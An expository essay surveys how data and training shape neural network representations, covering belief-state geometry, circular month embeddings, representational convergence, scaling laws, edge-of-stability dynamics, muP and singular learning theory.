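A hidden Markov process is a simple model of how a sequence of tokens is generated. The process is always in one of several states, which an observer can't see. At each step it moves to a new state or stays in the same one, and emits a token that the observer can see, both at random with fixed probabilities.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. The state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

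The best possible predictor of this sequence keeps a running probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is its belief state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

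Before the first token, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, it becomes

η(A) = (0.850, 0.075, 0.075)

Suppose the next token is B. The hidden state may have changed in the meantime, so the probability of state 1 is now 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two have 0.11375 each. Multiplying each by the probability that the state emits B gives

(0.7725 × 0.075, 0.11375 × 0.85, 0.11375 × 0.075) = (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085)

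These add up to 0.1632, and dividing by that total gives

η(AB) = (0.355, 0.593, 0.052)

For the sequence BA, the first two numbers would swap places, since the more recent token counts for more.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The update for A maps the triangle onto a smaller one closer to the corner for state 1, and the updates for B and C do the same for their corners. After one token, every possible belief lies in one of three small triangles. After two tokens, it lies in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. The full set of beliefs therefore consists of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, which makes it a fractal.

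### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. The network never received the hidden states or the beliefs. They then ran it on all possible sequences of up to ten tokens, calculated the correct belief b for each one, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that best fit

b ≈ W a + c

where a is the final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

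The regression is unlikely to have forced the data into the fractal shape, because it had only 195 adjustable numbers to fit far more sequences (59,049 of length ten alone). When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the fractal but breaks its connection to the inputs, all the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the rest.

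Mess3 is a fairly easy case, however, because one can calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities and vice versa, so any network that predicts the next token well must contain the belief in some form. A harder test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Storing the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is random, but it does help predict the third. The network stored such information anyway. Distances between its vectors matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, which makes sense because the last layer needs only the information that predicts the next token.

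These experiments show that the beliefs are present in the activations, but they do not test whether the network uses those beliefs to compute the next one.

### What attention does to Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, but an attention head looks at all earlier tokens at once and adds up what it copies from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the head should do under this restriction. In their formula, each token contributes a separate correction to the starting belief π:

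r = π + Σₛ (belief given only token s − π)

In Mess3, a token's correction shrinks by a constant factor with each step further back. For the sequence AB in the example above, adding the corrections gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145), whereas the correct belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The sum is not yet a proper belief because one of its entries is negative.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and found a different fractal after attention. Their theory correctly predicted its shape and the attention weights. The MLP then turned this fractal into the correct belief geometry. So the data determined the final geometry, the architecture determined the intermediate one, and the theory could predict both.

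### How far this reaches natural language

Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, and any realistic candidate would have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions. If the process had independent parts, a network could use far fewer dimensions by tracking each part separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five three-state processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions covered 95 percent of the variation, while a joint belief would have needed 135 to cover the same share.

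They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five parts depend on one another, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more dimensions later if there was a lot of noise. Training therefore favours representing the parts separately, even when they aren't quite independent. This is encouraging for interpretability, but it conflicts with the idea that a network's structure simply matches that of its data.

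There is little evidence from real language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of autoencoder entries whose joint activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single entry did. This was not true of any of the three random control groups, but with so few controls the difference could be chance. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass this test, and 5 of the 16 passed, all five would be real groups 29 percent of the time. Levinson calls the result preliminary, and there are no known hidden states to check it against.

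Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this problem by adding a hidden variable to ordinary text. One language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text partly learned to represent the belief of an optimal observer (R² = 0.49). A control network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score did not depend on learning the ring.

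More interestingly, the network's activations reflected the circular order of the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only text from before the first change. Later text still carries traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone would produce a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted the averages best, whereas in the control networks it fitted no better than a typical order. The circle explained 38 percent of the variation among the averages. Evidently, a network can learn how a variable's values are arranged from the way the variable changes over time, even in natural-looking text.

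### Why months form a circle

The calendar months have such an arrangement in ordinary language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They begin with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives every word one fixed vector. For words i and j they define a quantity that is approximately

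M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is positive if the words appear close together more often than they would by chance. Training a word embedding roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

In Wikipedia, M for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so it is about the same for June and August as for November and January. Each row in a table of M for all the months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place. The vectors that reproduce such a table always consist of sine and cosine waves.

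A smaller example with invented numbers shows why this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Apart from a component that all four share, which adds 0.55 to every dot product, the vectors are

| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
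| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

Winter and spring have a dot product of −0.05 + 0.55 = 0.5, and winter and summer have −0.40 + 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.2, as required. The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle in calendar order. The third bends the circle up and down like the rim of a saddle. It is small because neighbouring seasons resemble each other, so a wave that rises and falls once a year describes most of the table. If the association between months fades exponentially with the interval, the size of the wave with n cycles per year is roughly proportional to

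1 / √(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ says how slowly the association fades, measured in half-years. The slowest wave is always the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle.

Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of fading from Wikipedia, and the resulting predicted curves agreed well with trained word embeddings and with vectors inside Gemma 2 2B, a much more complicated model. In the word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has an unusual amount of text about them, which breaks the regularity of the data.

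In their most informative experiment, they erased all the co-occurrences between months from the table and calculated new word embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because the information remains in how often each month occurs near other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects the time of year, a variable that affects many words at once. This experiment only tested word embeddings, though, and nobody reports retraining a transformer on text without the sentences in which months co-occur.

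*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to many other symmetries. It also reproduces the spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models. But none of this explains how context changes a vector. A word embedding uses the same vector for "May" the month and "may" the verb, which shifts the month from its place in the circle. Gemma can use the surrounding words to distinguish the two, and the arrangement of its months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

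### Do all networks arrive at the same representation?

If data determine geometry, then the geometry of networks that learn about the same world should become more alike, even if one network is trained only on pictures and another only on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this is happening as models improve. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

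Two networks with different numbers of dimensions have no coordinates in common, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

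alignment = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

Language models that predicted text better also scored higher on similarity to vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

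The paper's explanation uses the same quantity M. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, two pictures would occur close together exactly as often as the two matching sentences. M would then be the same for pictures and sentences, and any learner that fits its dot products to M would arrive at the same geometry. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", the paper's own counterexample. More detailed captions did raise the alignment, as this argument would suggest.

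Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One common measure, CKA, compares the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another. For unrelated vectors, its value grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

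To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole calculation 200 times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

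Later papers in 2026 disagree about how much weaker the claim should be. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* finds that some large-scale relations among inputs also survive the correction, which suggests that the agreement goes beyond close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeats the neighbour test with up to a million pictures and finds a weaker trend. In a collection that large, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are probably all very similar dogs, so the test requires much finer agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that the score holds steady if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models still align much less with each other than two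 models of the same kind do.

Measures can also understate how similar two networks are. Longon and colleagues calculate that if a neuron in one network mixes three features equally, its correlation with a neuron for just one of them is at most 1/√3, or 0.58, even if both networks represent exactly the same features. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that vision and language models roughly match in which things they represent as similar, and that the match improves as models become more capable, but that it falls well short of a single common representation.

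### What the data leave open

The data seem to constrain what a network represents more than how it computes. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a ring, as word statistics predict, but does not rotate the ring to do calendar arithmetic. Networks trained on the same addition problems can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm, depending on their attention. The frequencies a network uses to add modulo 113 must come from its random starting weights or other accidents of training, since no frequency suits the task better than another.

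A hand-built transformer solves the task with the two random bits perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The data alone therefore don't force the geometry that Shai and colleagues found, and gradient-based training must contribute to it.

The way engineers divide text into tokens also affects what forms inside a network. Gemma 2 2B receives years one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because they end in the same digits. Some of the base-ten structure in language models may therefore come from the tokenizer as well as from the way people write numbers.

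The largest gap is in the description of the data. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of learning, acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". A hidden Markov process can produce any collection of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states, so we learn very little about English by calling it such a process unless we can also specify its states. Jerpelea remarks that people would not need language models if they could write down those states.

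A useful theory of data could be much less complete than that. A simple regularity in word counts was enough to predict the geometry of the words for months and years. But people already knew which words belonged together and whether to place them on a line or a circle. A general theory would have to find such groups of words, and the variables behind them, across a whole vocabulary.

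## Are there laws of training that explain how networks come to compute?

Whatever the data don't determine about a network depends on its architecture, starting weights and update rule. Simon and colleagues want to study training the way physicists study motion. Learning mechanics would describe how gradients move a network through the space of all possible weights, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects through space.

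In their paper, which appeared in April 2026 and was revised in November, they argue that such a theory is already emerging. They point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits in which enormous networks become simple, empirical laws, theories of the settings that engineers choose before training, and behaviour that recurs in very different systems. They want the theory to predict averages and totals, such as the loss, accurately, rather than follow individual weights. Prediction is one of seven requirements they set for the theory.

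### A network that theorists can solve

Without its nonlinear functions, a network with one hidden layer just multiplies its input by two matrices, giving W₂W₁x, and a single matrix could compute the same thing. But training the two matrices together is much more complicated than training one, because each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns. It splits the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. In a data set about living things, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

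Suppose that the input patterns don't overlap and that the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. Then one can follow each mode separately with two numbers: a, the connection from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and b, the connection from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

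τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the step size. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab grows as

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from a small value u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength after a time

t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − u₀) / u₀)

The time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a mode of strength 4 should appear about four times sooner than a mode of strength 1. With u₀ = 0.000001, the two modes grow like this:

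| Time, in units of τ | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.00002 |
| 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.00004 |
| 2.3 | 3.84 | 0.0001 |
| 6.9 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 8.5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The exact ratio here is 3.6, because both modes start from the same tiny value and the stronger one has further to grow. The ratio approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks.

The loss in this network stays flat, drops quickly, and then stays flat again until the next mode appears. The plateaus occur because b multiplies the gradient for a, and a multiplies the gradient for b, so neither learns much while both are small. A network with only one matrix has no plateaus. Its modes follow τ du/dt = s − u and all reach half their strength at the same time, 0.69τ. So depth makes the network learn the modes one after another, even when it adds nothing to what the network can compute.

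In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights stayed close to these curves, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. Something similar happens in the induction head theory of Muşat and colleagues, where one part of the network can hardly learn until another part has. The theory of linear networks explains when a network learns each mode, but the trained network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so there is no algorithm to explain.

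### Lazy and rich learning

Another way to simplify a network is to imagine that its layers are infinitely wide. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and the law works well for real gases. Networks have two such limits and behave very differently in each.

In the lazy limit, each weight moves so little that a straight-line approximation holds throughout training:

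f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output, θ₀ its starting weights and ∇f the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Theorists can then summarize the architecture in one function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. It stays fixed during training, so learning reduces to a standard regression problem, and theorists can predict the average error on new data quite accurately.

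The hidden activations also barely change from their values at random initialization. The network learns through tiny changes spread over all its weights, without developing new features. Networks do develop new features in the rich limit, which theorists reach by scaling the last layer by 1/width instead of 1/√width. The other weights must then change more to produce the same output.

The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a teacher with three. The student computes

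f(x) = (m / 200) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

The student's weights hardly moved when the multiplier m was 30, although the loss fell. When m was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. A given change in the weights changes the output 300 times as much when m is 30 as when it is 0.1, so with the larger m the student can fit the data while barely changing its weights.

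Someone who surveyed the neurons of a lazy network would find almost nothing that training had put there, so a theory of how networks come to compute has to cover the rich regime, which is much harder to analyse. The lazy theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs, but it may still apply to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line approximation during fine-tuning, which would suggest that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features in new ways.

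They also describe the discretization hypothesis, a belief behind much of this work. It holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere. Limiting a network's size should then save money but otherwise only do harm. If that is right, superposition is partly a side effect of limited size, since a network with unlimited width could give every feature its own dimension. Some of what interpretability researchers try to explain may therefore be missing from the infinite-size limits that theorists find easiest to solve.

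### Why the loss falls along a power law

In the best-known empirical law of deep learning, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters or the amount of data or computation. For example, Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured six Pythia language models in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) and found that the loss was proportional to N^(−0.083), where N is the number of parameters. With an exponent this small, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. A seventh, larger model did not fit the curve.

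Michaud and colleagues explain the power law by assuming that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or does not. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most frequent one is needed for a share of predictions

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every prediction that needs it. For a network with the first n quanta, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

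L(n) − L(∞) ∝ p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−α. If a network has to see a quantum in use some minimum number of times to learn it, the rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted curves, but the networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, once they were large enough or had enough data. A smooth law can therefore be an average over many abrupt changes.

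In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens also dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such tokens takes several quanta. That may be true, but it weakens the theory, because enough small steps can add up to almost any curve. They also sorted predictions into groups by their gradients and found tentative evidence that the group sizes followed a power law with about the right exponent.

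The model also predicts that the exponent for training time is smaller than the one for parameters, since rarer skills take longer to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the predicted training-time exponent is usually too small. It proposes an alternative model in which a network learns skills one after another. If each skill takes about the same time, the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim this model is complete either.

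The quanta model has the most direct consequences for interpretability of all the proposed laws of training. If it is right, mechanisms are real and separate, larger models contain the mechanisms of smaller ones, and one could list the mechanisms in order of importance. But the list would be very long. With α = 0.083, a network that had learned the million most common quanta would still lack the one it needed in about 30 percent of cases. A researcher's catalogue of the million most common mechanisms would leave the same share of cases unexplained.

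### Predicting the exponent from text

The quanta model takes its exponent from the frequencies of skills, and nobody can measure those directly. A better theory would calculate the exponent from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the loss as a function of the number of training tokens P. They need two properties of the text:

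- Uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, it exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^−γ.
- Tokens that are further apart have less to do with each other. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart is proportional to n^−β.

A network can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training data, and the size of these coincidences is proportional to 1/√P. The longest usable distance n* is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

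(n*)^−β ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns everything within that distance, its loss depends only on what lies beyond it:

L(P) − L(∞) ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use 3.7 times as much context and cut the avoidable loss by 35 percent. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of small transformers trained from scratch agreed with both predictions within the margin of error. The theory also gives a rescaling that should turn the separate curves for predictions from 1, 2, 3 or more earlier tokens into one curve, and it did so at least approximately.

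No parameter in this calculation was adjusted to make the learning curves fit. However, the only practical way to measure γ was from the losses of trained language models. Several quite different kinds of model gave similar values, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The margin of error for WikiText is fairly wide (0.141 ± 0.025). Correlations in WikiText also follow two different power laws, and the calculation uses the one for shorter distances.

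The largest uncertainty is scale, because the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time. Simon and colleagues count the result as progress but write that no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

The two theories also explain the same improvement differently. In one, more data helps because it exposes the network to rarer skills, and in the other because it lets the network use more distant words. Both could be true, since a skill that depends on distant words may also be rare. Power laws may also arise without either mechanism. Cagnetta and colleagues note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found them in networks trained on random walks, where the data contain no obvious power law, and that superposition can produce them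 too. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation, and the value of the exponent is a much better test.

### The edge of stability

A different law concerns the path that the weights take. Picture the loss as a landscape. Its sharpness S is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, or in mathematical terms the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If the weights are a distance x from the bottom of a valley in that direction, the loss is about ½Sx² and its gradient is Sx. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

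x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

The distance shrinks only if ηS is less than 2, so with η = 0.1 the sharpness must be below 20. At a sharpness of 19, every step multiplies x by −0.9, and the weights jump from side to side but settle down. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the distance is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness rose to about the limit of 2/η and then hovered there. At that limit, where one might expect training to fail, the loss bounced up and down but kept falling over longer periods. This happened for different architectures and learning rates.

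*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why the sharpness stops rising. In a real network, the sharpness S changes with the position y along some other direction, so the loss is about ½S(y)x². Its gradient along y is ½S′(y)x², so gradient descent moves the weights towards lower S, and moves them further when x is larger. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the jumps from side to side grow, which drives the weights to a flatter place. There the jumps shrink, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

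It is much less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues list the general case as an open problem. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that if it starts too high, a large learning rate first drives it down, and then it climbs back to 2/η.

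This law holds most exactly when every update uses the entire training set, which hardly anyone does. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the explanation to updates on small random batches. For updates on the entire training set, Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now describe the whole path of training as ordinary descent with an added curvature penalty, whose strength depends on the learning rate. They leave open how this penalty affects the features a network learns.

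Other laws describe the finished weights. In well-trained layers, the eigenvalues computed from the weight matrix tend to follow a power law, with an exponent near 2 in the best layers. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) derives this pattern using methods from statistical physics and tests its assumptions on a three-layer network. Measurements of this kind can predict, without any test data, which of several models will be more accurate. They can suggest that a layer is well trained, but they don't show what the layer does.

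### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has had its clearest practical success with the learning rate. Engineers have to choose one before training, and a bad choice can ruin a run. Testing many values on a very large model is too expensive, and the best value found on a small model is usually too high for a large one.

A rough calculation shows why. A neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. The changes made by training do not cancel, because each weight moves in the direction that helps. Adam, a common optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. The neuron's input can therefore change by about

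η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

which is proportional to ηn. In a network 32 times as wide, the same learning rate causes changes 32 times as large.

The remedy is to write the learning rate as η = η₀ × width^c and work out the exponent c for each type of layer. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, c is −1, so if a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, an engineer would use 0.000125 at a width of 8,192. The full recipe, called the Maximal Update Parameterization or μP, also rescales the starting weights and the output. Simon and colleagues show results from transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width grew under standard settings, but the best η₀ stayed nearly the same under μP.

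μP came out of the study of infinite width. Theorists asked which exponents keep training from either blowing up or stalling as the width grows, and found that all the workable choices lead to either lazy or rich learning. μP is the choice that lets features keep changing. The theory doesn't supply η₀, which still takes trial and error. It also describes what happens at infinite width, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths that engineers use.

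### Different designs, similar results

Simon and colleagues also argue that if very different networks behave alike, the explanation probably doesn't depend on their details. One of their examples is the growing resemblance between vision and language models. A more striking one comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random starting image. Two diffusion models with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Theorists have partly explained this by assuming that the networks rely mostly on nearby pixels, and the assumption yields accurate predictions of what the models generate.

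However, networks with similar outputs can use different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks do. When networks behave similarly, it is easier to build a theory of what they learn, but harder to infer how they compute it from their behaviour.

### Measuring how much room a solution has

Singular learning theory comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe and starts from geometry instead of motion. Many different settings of the weights can give the same loss, and the theory asks how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks as

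V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. If the loss near the minimum is x² + y², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions gives λ = d/2. If the loss is x² alone, these weights form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The linear network described earlier also has λ = 1/2, despite having two weights, because its loss is zero wherever ab = s. In effect, λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss, with directions that affect it only a little counted as fractions.

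This quantity matters for an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights and favours those that fit the data. Its preference for one region over another depends on fit and on volume. With n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 30. The simple solution is favored up to about 20,000 examples, and the complicated one after that. If the losses are equal, the solution with the smaller λ is always favored, and *Patterning* (2026) uses this to predict which of two algorithms a learner will prefer. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies similar reasoning to grokking, the delay between memorizing and generalizing that Nanda and colleagues saw in their addition network.

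Unlike an ideal Bayesian learner, however, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the region with the lowest F. The main theoretical uncertainty in this approach is how closely the two agree in large networks.

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by disturbing the weights. They take a trained network with weights w*, add random noise at every step while the gradient pulls the loss down, and use a kind of spring to keep the weights near w*. Then they measure how far the loss L(w) rises on average. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula

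λ̂ = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

where β sets the strength of the pull relative to the noise. The formula gives the right answer for a bowl in d dimensions, where the average rise is d/(2nβ) if the spring is weak, so that λ̂ = d/2. In a valley, much of the noise moves the weights along the floor, where the loss doesn't rise, so the estimate is lower.

The estimates can be unreliable. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), sampling is not guaranteed to settle on the right value, and exact answers for comparison exist only for a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks. A strong pull keeps the sample close to w* but makes the estimate noisier, while a weak one may let the weights move to a different solution. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports estimates for a small network of 157 ± 57 for the whole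 network and 147 ± 2 for a single MLP. The estimate for one inactive neuron was negative, which makes no sense for a volume.

### What these measurements show in language models

Barez and colleagues report that λ can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar, so it is useful for detecting that something inside a model has changed. But λ is a single number, so two unrelated algorithms could have the same value.

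Researchers have therefore begun to estimate it for separate parts. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracks single heads, MLPs, layers and whole models during training on a bracket-closing task, and collects 49,588 estimates. The researchers had to scale the sampler's settings by hand for parts of different sizes, so comparisons between a head and a whole layer are less reliable than comparisons of the same head at different times.

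*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) goes further towards describing what a network has learned. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how the estimate for each part of a network would change if a certain kind of text became slightly more common in the data. Tokens that affect the parts in similar ways probably involve similar internal structure, so the method groups tokens by their susceptibilities. In Pythia-14M, a very small language model, this produced 510 clusters that people could interpret, for patterns ranging from general features of language to quirks of the data set. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

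Of the clusters, 50.8 percent matched features found by sparse autoencoders. The two methods use quite different measurements, so the agreement is some evidence that these features are real. The other clusters could be structure that autoencoders miss or patterns that the sampling created, and the match rate doesn't show which. The clusters show which inputs depend on similar structure, much as a neuron's label shows which inputs activate it, but they don't show how the parts work together. *Patterning* proposes using the measurement in reverse, to choose training data that would produce a desired structure. That would be a stronger test, because it would require deliberately changing what forms inside a network.

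### From averages to a particular network

Laws that hold for nearly all networks can't explain how those networks differ. For example, knowing that a network's loss follows a power law, or that its sharpness was near 2/η, doesn't help us determine whether it adds with the clock or the pizza algorithm. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but they hope it will support interpretability as physics supports biology.

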